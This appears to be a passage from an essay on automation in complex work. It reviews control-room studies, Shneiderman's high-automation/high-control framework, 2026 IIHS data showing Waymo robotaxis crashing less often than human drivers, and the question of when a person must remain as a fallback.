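In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The crews' situation awareness improved as a computer did more of their procedures, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

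Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the crews had to deal with a plant valve that did not close, while the automation itself kept working. Reliable automation might well help a crew with a broken valve, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when the automation fails.

They also objected that the awareness measure covered which readings were important, not their current values. The study did not measure routine performance and, with eight crews in each condition, may have been too small to detect differences. The operators' own ratings did show the predicted trend towards feeling out of the loop.

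Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Wickens and colleagues make the stronger argument about that experiment, but they concede the larger point that the meta-analysis contained few studies of real operators at work. Control room designers can't yet use a scale to determine the right amount of automation.

### High automation with high human control

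Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the scale for another reason. A single line from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman draws them as two separate dimensions, so a system can be high or low on each.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle | Surgical robot that lets the surgeon make finer cuts |
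| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

For most complex tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to combine high automation with high human control. He accepts full computer control where there is no time for a person to act, as with an airbag, and full human control where people want to master a skill. He also warns against too much automation, citing MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, and against too much human control, which he would prevent with devices such as interlocks that stop pilots from using reverse thrust before landing.

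The trade-off remains in some cases. If a driver and a motor disagree about the angle of a steering wheel, more authority for one means less for the other. Shneiderman's combination of high automation and high human control is possible when the person and the machine control different things. For example, a surgeon decides where to cut while a robot steadies the instrument, so a better robot gives the surgeon more control over the result. The framework includes no way to measure control, so it is more useful for suggesting designs than for predicting how well they will work.

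Shneiderman's advice to car makers conflicts with the cliff-edge principle. He approves of adding features one at a time, from anti-lock brakes to lane control and automatic braking, and refining each as drivers use it. Young and Stanton would accept anti-lock brakes, but would object to features that together leave the driver little to do except watch.

### Watching a machine and steering one

The middle ground between full automation and none can mean a machine that does most of a task while a person watches for mistakes, or a machine that keeps working while a person steers it. Most arguments in this debate apply much more strongly to one than to the other.

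| Concern | If the person mainly watches | If the person keeps steering |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering attention | Serious, and worse as the machine improves | Smaller, because decisions keep coming |
| Fading skill | Affects both judgement and manual skill | Mainly affects manual skill |
| Sudden takeovers | The usual response to a failure | Still possible, but smaller corrections may be enough |
| Extra work at busy times | Small until something fails | Serious if the controls are slow |
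| Person and machine getting in each other's way | Mostly at the takeover | A continuing risk |

Young and Stanton's evidence comes almost entirely from people who watch automation. Taken literally, their rule also excludes machines that people steer, but the RoboFlag experiment that combined plays with manual control is evidence against excluding them. In the 1999 experiment, however, active involvement in generating options made participants perform worse.

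A driver's role can also change while using the same automation. In traffic, the driver directs it by setting the speed and choosing the lanes, but after an hour on an empty motorway, the driver may only be watching.

### The crash record of driverless cars

Most of this debate took place before anyone could compare driverless cars with human drivers on public roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made that comparison in July 2026. Its study, *Rise of the machines*, covered driverless Waymo taxis in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. These are Level 4 vehicles, which do all the driving within certain areas and conditions.

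The researchers counted crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Over the roughly 50 million miles in the study, that is about 64 crashes, compared with about 203 for average human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower. The taxis ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often, and other drivers ran into them 40 percent less often.

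The advantage varied between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an advantage of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, while in Austin the taxis crashed slightly more often than human drivers, though the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent rules about which crashes are reportable may explain some of the variation. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so the study doesn't show how the taxis compare with a sober, attentive driver.

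Waymo's own figures are more favourable. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, or about 3.1 fewer per million miles. The IIHS figures imply only about 2.8 fewer crashes per million miles even when all reportable crashes are counted, so the two comparisons probably use different human baselines, though both show the taxis crashing much less often than human drivers.

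This is strong evidence for one half of the "all or nothing" argument, that full automation can be safer than human driving. It is also a reason not to wait for driverless taxis that never crash, because people would have driven Waymo's miles in the meantime and crashed more often.

### The missing comparison

The Waymo record can't show whether partly automated cars are less safe than manual ones, which is the other half of the argument. Drivers can switch on a Level 2 system for an easy stretch of motorway and switch it off in town, whereas the taxis in the study worked in four cities. Even if Level 2 cars had fewer crashes per mile than the taxis, the easier roads might explain it. A fair test would compare similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads, with and without the automation.

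Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine the research on drivers' attention because earlier findings conflicted. Some studies had found that partial automation disrupted drivers' mental workload, while others had found that workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some had also found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on. Looking away more could plausibly cause more crashes, but a glance away doesn't necessarily lead to one, and the automation may prevent some collisions that an inattentive driver would have had.

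Individual accidents show that the danger is real. Shneiderman cites the National Transportation Safety Board, which warned in its report on a fatal 2016 Tesla crash against adding automation "because we can" without considering the person who has to use it. He thinks "Autopilot" suggests more ability than the system has, and criticises the designers for letting drivers ignore warnings to pay attention. An accident like this shows one way partial automation can fail, but not whether it fails more often than people do.

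### When full automation still needs a person

Waymo was able to run taxis without drivers by limiting them to places and conditions that the cars could handle. Designers who follow this approach can reach full automation much sooner than Young and Stanton expected, but they have to decide what the machine should do when it reaches those limits.

A machine needs a human fallback if it could face a situation it can't handle and has no safe way to wait. A driverless taxi can often pull over, so somebody can sort out the problem later. An airliner can't stop in the air, so either its automation has to reach a runway by itself or somebody on board or on the ground has to be ready to help.

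The fallback can be an easier task than the one the machine was doing. In thick fog, for example, pilots can abandon an automatic landing, climb away and go somewhere else. They must notice the problem in time, so they still need good feedback about a landing they couldn't do by hand.

With a pacemaker or an airbag, a person has no time to intervene. Shneiderman wants designers to compensate with careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of how the devices perform in large-scale use. People still correct the automation by changing its design after studying many cases.

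Even stopping is not safe everywhere. If a driverless car stops on a railway crossing, someone may need to move it at once. If that person is watching many cars from a control centre, they have to understand a situation they have only just seen, as drivers do when a Level 3 car alerts them to take over.
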